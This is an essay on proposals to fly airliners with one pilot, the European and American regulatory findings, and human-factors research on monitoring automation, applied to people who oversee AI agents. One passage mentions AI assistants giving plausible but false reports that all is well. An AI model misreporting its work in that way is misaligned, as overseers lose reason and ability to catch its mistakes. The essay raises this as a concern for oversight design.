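# Single-pilot airliners and AI agents: how much monitoring one person can do

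## Two-pilot crews and the proposals to fly with one

An airliner carries at least two pilots. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) requires two on commercial flights in any turbojet and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Manufacturers have asked regulators to relax that requirement, at first for the cruise and perhaps later for the whole flight. Such arrangements are collectively called reduced-crew operations. Much of the argument about them concerns monitoring. The autopilot of a modern airliner holds the aircraft on course for most of a flight, so much of the second pilot's work is to watch the instruments, the automation and the other pilot. Someone who supervises an AI agent, a system that works through a long task with little human input, has a similar job and often does it alone.

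### How two pilots share the work

At any moment, one of the two is the pilot flying and the other is the pilot monitoring. The pilot flying controls the flight path, either by hand or, for nearly all of the cruise, by setting the autopilot. The pilot monitoring usually handles the radio, reads the checklists and checks what the pilot flying and the autopilot are doing. The captain and first officer commonly swap roles from one flight to the next, though the captain stays in command throughout.

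When a controller clears a cruising flight to a higher level, the pilot monitoring reads the instruction back. The pilot flying dials the new altitude into the autopilot and calls it out, and the pilot monitoring checks that the display matches the controller's instruction. Both then watch the aircraft level off at the assigned altitude. Between such events, the pilot monitoring compares the remaining fuel with the plan, looks at the weather ahead and scans the engine and system displays. Everything may be normal for hours at a time.

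Comparing the two altitudes is a cross-check, in which a second person verifies an action or decision before its effects become hard to undo. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, a study for EASA, call cross-checking one of the cornerstones of flying with a crew. It catches slips (pressing the wrong button), lapses (forgetting a step) and mistakes (carrying out a bad plan correctly). Pilots also check each other's condition. A co-pilot can notice closing eyes, sweating or an input that makes no sense, then ask a question and judge the answer.

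If the pilot flying collapses, the pilot monitoring takes over. *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites American accident data for 1980 to 1989. In scheduled airline service there were 51 cases of pilot incapacitation, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft. Charter and other on-demand flights had 32 cases and 32 deaths, and every death was on a flight with a single pilot. Charter aircraft differ from airliners in other ways, but it is hard to see what other than a second pilot could have saved most of those flights.

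According to *Single Pilot Commercial Aircraft* (2019), from Britain's Aerospace Technology Institute, flight decks commonly held five people half a century earlier. Besides the two pilots, there might be a radio operator, a navigator and a flight engineer. Better radios let the pilots talk to controllers themselves, navigation computers replaced the navigator's plotting, and automatic monitoring of engines and systems replaced the flight engineer. Each of these changes gave a specialist's task to a machine and left two pilots to check each other. Supporters of a smaller crew can present one pilot as the next step in the series, but going from two to one removes that check, so the safety record of the earlier reductions is weak evidence about this one.

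### What the proposals would change

Extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), the proposal closest to practice, would leave one pilot alone at the controls during the cruise while the other rests on board. Travel Tomorrow, a travel news site, reports that Airbus and Dassault applied to EASA for approval of eMCO between 2019 and 2022. The aim is to operate long-haul flights with fewer pilots. These flights now carry extra pilots so that two can stay at the controls while others sleep.

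Roelen (2023), in *Baseline Risk Assessment Framework*, describes how one pilot would fly alone while the other rests. Before the rest period, the two pilots brief each other on the state of the aircraft, the route ahead, the procedures for anything abnormal and the state they expect at the end of the period. The autopilot must be on, and the aircraft must have no failure that would force the period to end early. Rest periods would probably not be allowed on some stretches of the route, such as those over high mountains. One pilot then leaves to sleep. The simulator trials for EASA allowed 150 minutes between that pilot's departure and return, including time to wake up fully and a second briefing. If a problem arises sooner, the pilot flying alone ends the rest period and calls the other back.

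Pilots already do something like this for shorter periods. EASA's guidance on "controlled rest" lets one pilot of a two-pilot crew nap for up to 45 minutes, then take 20 minutes to recover before taking control again. The eMCO period is about three times as long and would be a planned part of the flight.

During that period, nobody does the pilot monitoring's job. The pilot flying also navigates, talks on the radio and has to check their own decisions. Sensors in the aircraft are supposed to detect if the pilot falls asleep or collapses, and a member of the cabin crew might look in, perhaps every 15 minutes. The sleeping pilot can be woken to help, but may need up to 35 minutes after waking to think clearly.

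Single-pilot operations (SiPO to EASA, SPO to NASA) go further, with one pilot flying a large airliner from take-off to landing and no second pilot on board. Proposals differ in who or what does the rest of the work.

One proposal replaces the second pilot with an operator on the ground. An operator assigned to a single flight throughout can do nearly everything the pilot monitoring does now, over a data link. Rutten and colleagues thought this unrealistic, because it has no benefit over a two-pilot crew and makes communication between the two harder. In the more plausible version, one operator follows several flights and gives one of them full attention when its pilot needs help. Until then, the pilot on board monitors alone, and the operator monitors the whole group less closely. Neither the ground station nor the operator's training has been designed in any detail, and the scheme depends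 on a reliable data link that nobody can hijack.

Another version gives the second pilot's tasks to software, either conventional automation or an AI co-pilot that would follow the flight, check the pilot's actions and offer advice. The pilot and the software then monitor each other. Rutten and colleagues point out that if the only pilot collapses just after take-off, the aircraft has to detect it almost at once, decide whether to carry on or abort, choose an airport, fly there and land. An aircraft that can do all this can in practice fly itself. The human is then needed for decisions in situations nobody foresaw and otherwise mostly monitors, so the single pilot, who was meant to do the flying, ends up as the pilot monitoring while the machine flies.

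One less ambitious proposal is to train a flight attendant, a commuting pilot or an air marshal to land the aircraft in an emergency. That person could serve as a backup but would not monitor the flight continuously, and would need to stay in practice. Another is for regulators to let one pilot fly today's airliners, as they do with some small aircraft. Rutten and colleagues rule this out because the standards for small aircraft accept a lower level of safety, partly on the grounds that an accident kills fewer people. An airliner carries ten to a hundred times as many passengers.

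### The European research programme

EASA holds all of these schemes to one test, an equivalent level of safety, which means they must be at least as safe as a two-pilot crew. It commissioned an EU-funded research project to find out whether eMCO could pass. The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) led the project, working with the German Aerospace Centre (DLR) and others, and the final reports came out in June 2025.

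The project first described a normal two-pilot cruise in enough detail to compare eMCO with it. Roelen drew up 26 scenarios, from a routine call to air traffic control to an engine failure or a hijack, and listed what each pilot and the aircraft would have to do under either arrangement. Each scenario is drawn as a branching diagram. The one for the planned return to a two-pilot crew branches on whether the woken pilot is fully awake, whether the two pilots complete a briefing, and whether they agree who does what, which gives eight possible endings. The best ending meets all three conditions, and the worst has a groggy pilot back in the seat with no briefing and no agreed task. Roelen planned to calculate risk by assigning a probability to every branch and a severity to every ending.

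The evidence came from literature reviews, industry interviews, a pilot survey with about 6,300 responses, and two simulator studies. One study used an Airbus A320 simulator to examine sleep, fatigue and boredom, and the other used an A350 simulator to examine normal flight and failures. In the final report, Rutten and colleagues described the scenarios in words and did not calculate the risk of any outcome. Their conclusion is therefore a judgement about what manufacturers and researchers have shown so far, and does not estimate how much more dangerous eMCO would be.

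Rutten and colleagues concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". One of the main reasons was the loss of cross-checking. In many scenarios, such as a loss of airspeed, a fuel leak or a storm on the route, no second person would check the pilot's decisions. They expected that software could check some predictable tasks but found no technology or procedure that covers the rest. The lone pilot would have to check their own decisions, and a person who has misunderstood a situation will find it hard to notice the mistake.

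The other obstacles were detecting incapacitation, drowsiness and fatigue, the slow return to alertness after sleep, and ordinary bodily needs. Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between toilet breaks on average, but the planned period alone is longer, and the lone pilot cannot leave the seat.

The finding has two limits. EASA states that the researchers took the current cockpit design as their reference, while manufacturers intend eMCO for aircraft with new equipment. The manufacturers also did not supply details of that equipment, so in several scenarios Rutten and colleagues wrote that they could not estimate how well it would support the crew. A better cockpit might close some of the gaps, but whoever wants to remove the second pilot bears the burden of proof and cannot meet it with undisclosed systems.

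The project did much less work on single-pilot operations. The companion report is a preliminary review based on the eMCO work and the literature, with no trials of its own. It found the same problems, but they are harder to solve because there is no second pilot on board to wake.

### Where regulators, manufacturers and unions stand

In January 2025, before the reports appeared, Goytia (2025) wrote in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* that the agency had moved its decision from 2027 to 2030. When the research came out, trade journalists described the result as a pause, among them Gilbert, in *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations*. EASA itself says it wants better cockpit technology and more research before it explores the feasibility of smaller crews again. Its rulemaking will meanwhile concentrate on advanced equipment for flights with two pilots,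 where the equipment would have to prove useful before anyone used it to argue for single-pilot flights. The agency has in mind a "smart cockpit" that lightens workload and monitors how alert the crew is.

Testing a new system on two-pilot flights first is cautious, but those flights can only partly show how it would work with one pilot. They can show whether the system gives false alarms or catches errors, but not how a pilot behaves when using it without a second pilot. Work on the equipment has continued nonetheless. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September 2026 that the agency was moving towards AI requirements specific to each area of aviation, as developers demonstrated cockpit systems in Cologne.

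Airbus has presented eMCO as a gain for crews. According to Travel Tomorrow, the company said its new technology would let pilots "better organise their presence in the cockpit" during the cruise. In a December 2022 presentation, which Rutten and colleagues summarise, Airbus said an eMCO aircraft would have to cope with a drowsy or incapacitated pilot, give more help with system failures, reduce the risk of error and allow a safe lavatory break. The researchers published a similar list of gaps two and a half years later, so the two sides largely agree on what is missing. It is still unclear whether Airbus can supply it.

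Pilots' unions reject the idea however advanced the technology. A working paper for the 42nd Assembly of ICAO, the United Nations body for civil aviation, argued that automation can make a two-pilot crew safer but cannot make up for the absence of one pilot. The Air Line Pilots Association and its international counterpart, IFALPA, lead the unions' campaign, Safety Starts with 2. The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined in December 2026, bringing in cabin crew, air traffic controllers and engineers. In ITF's announcement, *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, the flight attendants' leader Sara Nelson said that "one pilot means no backup". That overstates the case against eMCO, since a second pilot is asleep a few metres away, though it is fair to ask how soon that pilot could help.

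Nelson also called the proposals cost-cutting, but Rutten and colleagues expected no economic benefit, assuming the limits on pilots' working hours stay as they are. Savings might come if regulators let crews work longer because they had rested on board, but the researchers found no sign of such a plan. Unions have jobs to protect and manufacturers have aircraft to sell, so what either side says about the other's motives does little to resolve the dispute.

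### The American decision on Cessna Citations

A separate dispute in the United States concerns Cessna Citations, which are small business jets. Some older models weigh more than 12,500 pounds (about 5.7 tonnes), and their certificates require two pilots. From 1984 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) granted exemptions that let one pilot fly them after special training, but it withdrew that permission at the end of September 2026. The decision does not affect airliners or newer light jets whose certificates allow a single pilot, such as the Citation CJ series.

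The FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) gives the reasons. Reviewers found incomplete records, training in the wrong kind of device and checks that examiners had falsified. Of 14 exemption holders in one category, 13 lost their exemption or failed to get it extended. Another problem was that the exemptions belonged to training companies, which had no further contact with pilots once they had qualified, so a pilot might keep flying alone without knowing that the exemption had lapsed.

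According to the FAA's notice, the older Citations flown by one pilot had about twice the accident rate, over 18 years, of lighter Citations also flown by one pilot. The agency calculated that rate per aircraft, without adjusting for hours flown. Because both groups flew with one pilot, the difference may reflect the aircraft, the training or the owners, and it doesn't measure what a second pilot adds. *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion* (2026), an article in the trade magazine Aviation International News, reports that FAA administrator Bryan Bedford put the accident record of the exempted flights at more than twice that of two-pilot flights, which is not the comparison in the notice.

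In October Bedford told a business aviation convention that talks could continue. He showed interest in a supplemental type certificate, the approval an owner needs to modify an existing design. Daleo (2026), in *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations*, says that route would require proof of equivalent safety, through more training and possibly changes to the aircraft. The episode matters for airliners mainly as a warning about the conditions for flying alone. Permission depended on training and checks, and for years the agency did not know that many of them were not happening.

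### From the lone pilot to the overseer

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools, with limited human input. It might rewrite part of a company's software, run the tests and correct what fails. The overseer is the person responsible for noticing and correcting the agent's mistakes. Rutten and colleagues foresee a similar role for the single pilot of a highly automated airliner, who would have to recognise when a machine that usually acts correctly makes a mistake.

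A lone pilot's job may only superficially resemble that of a person overseeing AI agents. A pilot has years of training and watches one aircraft follow a route filed in advance, with alarms for the known failures. An overseer may have several agents working on tasks that nobody has done in quite that form before. Monitoring also involves several activities: paying attention, cross-checking, calling for help, using machine assistance, dividing time among systems, and serving as one safeguard among others. Evidence about lone pilots may apply to people overseeing AI agents for some of these activities but not others, so each has to be considered separately when judging how much one overseer can monitor.

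## What joint cognitive systems research says about handing over monitoring

A single-pilot airliner needs someone or something else to do the second pilot's work. When NASA began studying single-pilot operations in 2012, its researchers listed everything the two pilots do and asked who or what could take over each task. In *Reduced Crew / Single Pilot Operations for Commercial Aircraft*, a 2015 summary of the programme, Johnson reports that the pilot monitoring mostly has short, separate tasks, such as radio calls and operating the aircraft's systems. Many of these seemed to suit a ground operator, while continuous tasks such as holding a course or watching a system seemed to suit automation on board.

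Researchers who study joint cognitive systems doubt that a crew's work can be divided neatly into separate tasks. They treat people and machines as one unit that perceives, decides and acts, an approach Erik Hollnagel and David Woods set out in their book *Joint Cognitive Systems* (2005). They focus on whether that unit keeps control when conditions change. On this view, giving one task to a machine changes the tasks that stay with the person, so a list of who does what today is a poor guide to the work that will remain.

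### Lists of what people and machines do better

The practice of dividing work between people and machines by ability goes back to a 1951 report on air traffic control, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. It contained eleven statements about what each does better. People were listed as better at noticing faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising and using judgement, and machines at fast responses, routine repetition, calculation and doing many things at once. Later writers called this the MABA-MABA list, for "men are better at, machines are better at", and it is usually read to mean that each task should go to whichever does it better.

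Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, reject the method itself because it assumes that a machine can take over one task from a person without changing anything else. In practice, automation changes how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They want designers to ask instead, of people and automation, "How do we make them get along together?"

### How a cockpit remembers its speeds

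A small example shows most easily the work that a task list leaves out. *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* follows a few numbers through the cockpit of a McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a mid-sized jet. Its author, Hutchins, is a cognitive scientist with a pilot's licence who had watched crews on more than 100 airline flights. As an airliner slows to land, its crew extends slats and flaps, the movable parts of the wing that give more lift at low speed. Each setting has a lowest safe speed, which depends on the aircraft's weight.

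About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, the pilot monitoring reads the plane's weight from a display, say 121,600 pounds, and opens a booklet to the card for 122,000 pounds. The card gives a minimum speed of 227 knots with slats and flaps retracted, 177 with only the slats out, and a landing speed of 128 with full flaps. The pilot monitoring puts the card where both can see it and reads the speeds aloud. The pilot flying reads them back, and each pilot slides small markers, called speed bugs, to those speeds on the rim of their own airspeed dial. When the needle nears a marker, the pilot flying calls for the next setting and the pilot monitoring moves the lever. During the final approach, both pilots check their markers against each other's and against the card.

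By then the same numbers are on the card, on two dials and perhaps in two people's memories. Hutchins concludes that the cockpit as a whole remembers the speeds, because the pilots only have to see where a needle stands, not recall a figure. Some of the checking is a side effect of how the pilots divide the work. One pilot calls for the flaps and the other moves the lever, probably so that the pilot flying can keep both hands on the controls, but this also means a second person sees whether the speed suits the setting.

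A computer could work out the speeds and mark them on both dials faster than the pilots can, and without the copying errors that Hutchins thinks are the most common mistake in this task. But it would also remove the card, the reading aloud and the reading back. A task list would show the job as fully transferred, because nobody had listed those checks as tasks. In the manual procedure, though, if the pilot monitoring picks the wrong card, both dials will show the same wrong speeds until someone compares the card with the weight display.

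Hutchins shows how such checks can happen but does not count how often they catch an error. He thought it was probably impossible to predict how many more checks a required check would prompt, because that depends on how much time the pilots have and whether they feel things are going well.

### What is left for the person

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) writes mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She argues that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of the remaining tasks. The operator must also monitor the automation and either take over or call for help when it fails.

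Suppose, for example, that software takes over the pilot monitoring's job of regularly comparing the remaining fuel with the plan. This creates new work, because someone has to load the current flight plan, choose how large a discrepancy should trigger an alert, and notice if the software stops working. When an alert comes, the pilot still has to work out whether it means a leak, a faulty gauge or a stronger headwind than forecast.

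The pilot also loses the knowledge that came from doing the old task. Someone who compares the figures every half hour knows whether the margin is shrinking, how fast, and since when. Bainbridge found that this kind of knowledge takes time to build. Plant operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over the controls to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over without warning can't prepare this way. Skills also fade without practice, so someone who has only watched for months may handle the controls like a beginner when a fault calls for more skill than usual.

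The person is left with the cases the software cannot handle, and may not notice them until late. Automatic control can compensate for a developing fault so well that the readings look normal until it can no longer compensate. For this reason, Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail in ways that are obvious to the operator.

She also thought that monitoring asks too much of people. Laboratory studies had shown that people cannot pay attention for long to a display where little happens, so an alarm has to alert them, and then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. When a computer makes decisions better and faster than a person, Bainbridge calls monitoring it "an impossible task". The person cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. If the designers brought in the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is also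 unclear on what grounds the person should overrule it.

That argument goes too far as a general rule, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. A pilot who could not plan a diversion as fast as a computer can still see that the chosen runway is closed. The argument is strongest where a proper check takes about as much time and skill as the work itself, as it may when an overseer reviews a long program written by an AI agent. Bainbridge cites an experiment by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

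### What working together requires

In *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) tried to identify what automation would need to work well in a team with people. They began with groups of people and found four requirements. The first is an agreement, usually unspoken, to work towards shared goals, clear up misunderstandings and warn the others before dropping out, which they call the Basic Compact. Members must also be able to predict roughly what the others will do, so that they can plan their own part. They must be directable, meaning that each can get the others to change what they are doing when conditions change. And they need common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that all of them share.

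People lose common ground unless they maintain it. During an army exercise that the researchers observed, an important event appeared on a display shared by the whole staff. The commander could not tell whether one officer had seen it, so he phoned to check. Two pilots sitting side by side can often check this with a glance.

Klein, Woods and colleagues add that a machine must make its state, intentions and limits obvious. Flight-deck automation often fails to do this. For example, when ice builds up on one wing, the autopilot may correct for the uneven lift without showing the crew that it is doing so until it nears its limit. The pilots then take over late, with an aircraft that suddenly pulls to one side. A human co-pilot would probably have mentioned that the aircraft was getting harder to hold level. The usual remedy is an alarm at a fixed threshold, which tends to sound either too early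 and too often or too late.

These requirements can conflict. Every signal takes some of the receiver's attention, so a machine that reports everything is also hard to work with. A machine that adapts to its user may become harder to predict. An earlier paper, *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002), names two essentials. People must be able to see what the automation is doing and will do next, and to redirect it easily.

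In 2004 Klein, Woods and colleagues saw no existing or foreseeable automation that could fully enter into an agreement as people do. Few machines then could understand much of what their operators said or did. Today's AI agents can state a plan, ask what the user meant and accept a correction in ordinary language, which makes them much easier to direct. But their reports are harder to rely on. Sellen and Horvitz (2023), in *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, warn that generative AI can produce plausible but false statements. A false report that all is well may be worse than no report, because it gives the person a reason to stop monitoring.

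### A wrong altitude in the autopilot

The altitude entry is a simple case for testing these ideas. Suppose an eastbound flight is cruising at 33,000 feet and the controller clears it to climb to 35,000. The pilot monitoring reads the instruction back correctly, but the pilot flying enters 36,000, a level normally used by traffic going the other way. If the aircraft climbs at 1,000 feet a minute, it will pass its assigned altitude after two minutes. The table shows who could notice the error, and compares the two-pilot crew with a lone pilot who makes the same error with today's automation.

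| When | Cue | Two pilots | One pilot and automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within seconds | The display shows 36,000, but the instruction was 35,000 | The pilot monitoring heard the instruction and checks the display against it | Only the pilot who made the slip can compare the two |
| After one minute, at 34,000 feet | The alert for the last 1,000 feet does not sound | Either pilot may notice the silence | The pilot may notice, if not busy |
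| After two minutes, at 35,000 feet | The aircraft keeps climbing | Both pilots should be watching it level off | The pilot may notice, if not busy |
| Shortly afterwards | The controller's screen shows the aircraft too high | The controller calls | The controller calls |

The second pilot helps most in the first few seconds, before the aircraft goes where it should not. Later, the lone pilot still has most of the same cues but may be busy with something else. In some airspace, the controller's screen also shows the altitude set in the autopilot, so the controller may notice sooner than the table indicates.

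The automation can't catch this error, because its only record of the instruction is the number the pilot dialled. The altitude alerter, which Hutchins counts among the cockpit's memory devices, compares the aircraft's height with that number, so it works normally but sounds 1,000 feet too late. Collision-avoidance equipment warns the pilot only if another aircraft is close.

If the pilot mishears the instruction as 36,000, the controller may catch the wrong number in the readback, and in a two-pilot crew the other pilot may have heard it correctly. A pilot flying alone has only the controller's check. If nobody catches the error, the display will match the number the pilot remembers, so looking at it again only confirms the mistake.

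Better software could close part of this gap. It would need to receive the instruction separately, through a text message from the controller or speech recognition, and compare it with the autopilot setting. It would respond almost at once and never tire, so it might well catch this slip more reliably than a human colleague. But it would also create work for the pilot, such as finding out whether a warning came from a wrong entry or a speech recognition error. If the system also entered the altitude, the pilot would no longer dial the number and might remember it less well.

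A second pilot can also object to the instruction itself, even when the first pilot has entered the altitude correctly. The aircraft may be too heavy to hold that altitude, for example, or a storm may lie ahead. Software that only compares two numbers would miss these problems. To catch them, it would need information about the weather, the aircraft and the route, and it would have to raise the objection in a way that the pilot took seriously.

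### The crews that NASA separated

In the autumn of 2012, Joel Lachter and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center tested what two pilots lose when they cannot see each other. Ten two-pilot crews flew difficult scenarios in a simple simulator with the automation of a current airliner. Each crew flew some scenarios side by side and others in separate rooms with an open microphone. The scenarios included problems that forced the crew to divert to another airport. The researchers compared flight performance, workload, communication and signs of confusion.

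Johnson reports little difference in objective performance between flights with the pilots together and flights with them separated. But the separated flights had many more incidents in which one pilot was confused about what the other was doing. Pilots were unsure which of them had control, whether the other was entering an altitude, or whether an entry into the flight computer was complete. Most preferred to fly together, and they rated the separated flights lower for safety, communication and coordination.

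According to NASA's summary, the pilots acknowledged each other's actions less and knew less about what the other was doing, including how the other was gathering information and making decisions. In a shared cockpit, a pilot can acknowledge a change with a nod or see the other's hand move to the altitude dial, but over a microphone someone has to say it aloud and may forget.

Supporters and opponents of single-pilot flight have both cited this result. In a paper against single-pilot operations, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) stresses the confusion and argues that replacing gestures with speech adds an impractical amount of work. *Status and Prospect of Human Factors Engineering Research on Single Pilot Operations*, a Chinese review by Xu, Chen and colleagues (2021), emphasises that performance did not differ significantly. Both readings are fair, but the study tested ten crews in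 a simple simulator, so it would probably have detected only a large difference in performance. Confusion that did no harm in ten crews might also matter over millions of flights.

In a second study, NASA put the captain in a realistic simulator and the first officer at a ground station. Eighteen crews flew even harder scenarios, some with tools designed to replace the lost cues. Touch panels showed who was responsible for each task and let the other pilot acknowledge a change. The pilots also had a video link and shared charts. With the tools, the crews exchanged more acknowledgements and talked more about their decisions. They handled every scenario successfully in all conditions, although they still preferred to sit together. Equipment can evidently restore some of what pilots lose when they sit apart, which weakens ALPA's claim that the extra communication is impractical.

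In both studies, two awake, qualified pilots attended to the same flight. The experiments therefore show the problems caused by separating a crew, but provide little evidence about those caused by removing one pilot. They also do not show whether a machine could supply the missing acknowledgements, a question NASA explored later in trials of automation as a teammate.

### The case for function allocation

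The separated crews became confused, as one would expect from the theory. But the theory could have explained almost any result for their performance. If they had flown badly, loss of common ground would explain it, and since they flew about as well as before, one can say that they adapted. De Winter and Dodou (2011) make this objection more generally in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. They accept that theories of how people and machines complement each other give designers a broad view of what to consider, but argue that such theories are hard to prove wrong and do not tell a designer whether to automate a particular function.

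De Winter and Dodou also think that critics have misread the 1951 report. It warned against assuming that people can monitor complex machines and take over when they break down. It said that pilots who rely on the autopilot may lose their manual skill, and that operators should have active roles. The report, which also contains the list, therefore made Bainbridge's main points three decades before her paper. This defends the report better than it defends the list, which mentions none of these problems and is the part people usually cite. Fitts later called his attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

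Other defenders no longer rely on the list. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed a model of types and levels of automation, which divides a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. For the altitude entry, software might display the controller's instruction beside the autopilot setting, warn of a mismatch, recommend a correction or change the setting itself. The designer has to choose one of these, and can't do that just from the advice to make people and machines get along.

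The model has also led to experiments, which the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) reviews. In general, automation that helps people gather and understand information harms their awareness of a situation least, and automation that carries out a whole function harms it most. More automation tends to improve results while everything works and worsen them when something fails. These findings favour showing the pilot both altitudes over silently correcting the wrong one. They also support Bainbridge's warnings, so the two schools disagree less about the facts than their rhetoric suggests.

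According to the National Academies, critics say that schemes that divide automation into levels treat people and machines as interchangeable and fix the division of work in advance. David Kaber and Mica Endsley reply that levels can change during a task, and that designers must decide how much to automate in any case. A more damaging objection is that existing models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. Jamieson and Skraaning, responding to Kaber, agree with him on this and write of a "frustrating discrepancy" between prediction and observation. The defenders' method is open to part of their own criticism, because the definite answers it gives may be wrong in a real control room or cockpit.

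Supporters of joint cognitive systems theory can answer that it does make predictions, though not numerical ones. Hutchins wrote that part of a theory's job is to help people look in the right places, and a trace like the one for the wrong altitude identifies a check that will disappear. *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)*, though sympathetic, credits Hutchins's analysis as an advance but argues that it still falls short of describing the cockpit as a joint system. Woods co-wrote several of the main texts, so their agreement with one another is not independent support.

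Some recent work combines the two approaches. A NASA paper, *How To Make the Most of Your Human*, argues that designers should first decide why a flight needs a human pilot at all, then give that person the tasks the role requires and use automation to cover specific weaknesses. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) cites a review that treats allocation as comparing the trade-offs between several possible designs. Combining the approaches seems sensible, because a designer needs a list of tasks to know what the options are, and then needs to trace how people would notice errors under each of them. Neither method gives a figure for how much one person can monitor, which has to come from measuring how people behave.

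### "Co-pilot" as a name for an AI assistant

Software companies have named their AI assistants after the co-pilot. Sellen and Horvitz think the metaphor is useful. They work at Microsoft, which sells assistants called Copilot. To them, the metaphor suggests a partner that works under human direction, can converse, has its own skills, and helps monitor the situation as a backup. Above all, they stress that the pilot, not the co-pilot, makes the critical decisions and bears the final responsibility.

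The name "copilot" describes an AI assistant's authority better than its work. In an airliner, the first officer often monitors while the captain flies. Many AI assistants instead write the text or the program, while the user reads the result and looks for mistakes. In cockpit terms, the assistant is the pilot flying and the user is the pilot monitoring, often with nobody to check the user.

A first officer is also more independent than Sellen and Horvitz's word "subservient" implies. First officers are qualified to fly the aircraft, and airlines expect them to challenge a captain who is making a mistake. Sellen and Horvitz themselves cite the 1977 Tenerife collision, aviation's deadliest accident, which happened partly because junior crew members were reluctant to question the captain. An assistant that does whatever the user asks would likewise fail to challenge the user's mistakes.

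Sellen and Horvitz suggest that designers consider having AI systems monitor people, as spelling checkers already do. The name "copilot" suits that arrangement. It is misleading for an agent that works alone for hours and then presents its result for approval, because it implies that the user has help with checking when only the user is checking.

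## How well people watch a system that rarely fails

People who monitor a reliable system spend nearly all their time watching it work. Psychologists have studied this kind of monitoring since the 1940s, when radar operators were missing targets. They have found several reasons why people miss faults. Faults are rare, so people want strong evidence before they report one. Attention may decline during a long watch. People check a machine less once it has proved reliable, and their thoughts drift. These problems have different causes, so a job may have only some of them.

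### Rare faults and the threshold for reporting them

Signal detection theory describes tasks in which a person must decide from uncertain evidence whether something is wrong. The hit rate is the share of real faults that the person reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal cases that the person reports as faults. Both rates depend on sensitivity, which is how well the person can tell faults from normal cases, and on the response criterion, which is how much evidence the person requires before reporting a fault.

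Suppose a gauge shows 100 on average when a system is healthy and 130 when it is faulty, with a standard deviation of 10 in both cases. A reading of 117 could be either. The person picks a threshold and reports every reading above it. The table gives the threshold that leads to the fewest mistakes, counting a miss and a false alarm as equally bad.

| Faults in 1,000 readings | Best threshold | Faults missed | Miss rate | False alarms |
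|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 115 | 33 | 7% | 33 |
| 100 | 122 | 22 | 22% | 12 |
| 10 | 130 | 5 | 51% | 1 |

The miss rate rises from 7% to about half because faults are rarer, even though the gauge is equally good in every row and the person makes the best possible use of it. With ten faults, a threshold of 115 would still catch nine of them, but it would also produce about 66 false alarms. That could be worthwhile in a cockpit, where a miss may do far more harm than a false alarm. But someone who has to investigate seven false alarms for every real fault may well stop investigating.

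*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research, describes an experiment in which participants saw a row of six disks every two seconds and had to report when one was slightly larger. The share of rows with a larger disk varied from 2% to 36%. When larger disks were rarer, participants found a smaller share of them but also raised fewer false alarms. A weaker ability to see the difference would have made them miss more larger disks without reducing false alarms, so they had probably become more reluctant to report.

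This explanation applies only when the evidence is ambiguous. If the controller said 35,000 feet and the autopilot display shows 36,000, anyone who compares the two will see the error. The rarity of errors may still matter, because a pilot who has hardly ever found a wrong altitude may not compare them.

### How attention declines during a long watch

People get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch for them, an effect called the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth demonstrated it in 1948 with volunteers who watched a pointer step round a dial and reported the occasional double step. Their performance had clearly dropped after the first half hour. Klein and Feltmate recount that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

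The decline is substantial in laboratories. In 1995, See and colleagues combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell by an average of 0.71 on a standardised scale, on which researchers usually call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Among types of task with at least five conditions, the average fall ranged from 0.38 to 0.91.

Researchers still disagree about what declines. In the gauge example, a tired watcher might become worse at telling the two kinds of reading apart, raise the threshold for reporting, or stop looking for a while. Klein and Feltmate note that someone who stops looking produces fewer hits and fewer false alarms, which is hard to distinguish from a mixture of the other two changes. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, add that many common tasks produce too few false alarms to measure sensitivity reliably. A 2026 experiment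 by McCarley and colleagues found changes in the threshold for reporting and in lapses of attention but none in sensitivity, which conflicts with See's conclusion.

Researchers also disagree about why people become less vigilant over time. Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) argue in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* that watching is hard work and that people run short of the attention it needs. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, an editorial on a set of new papers, describe experiments in which performance declined less among participants with more motivation or interest. People may therefore partly be deciding that the task is no longer worth their full attention. Rest should help someone whose attention is depleted, but someone who is bored may need a reason to care about the task.

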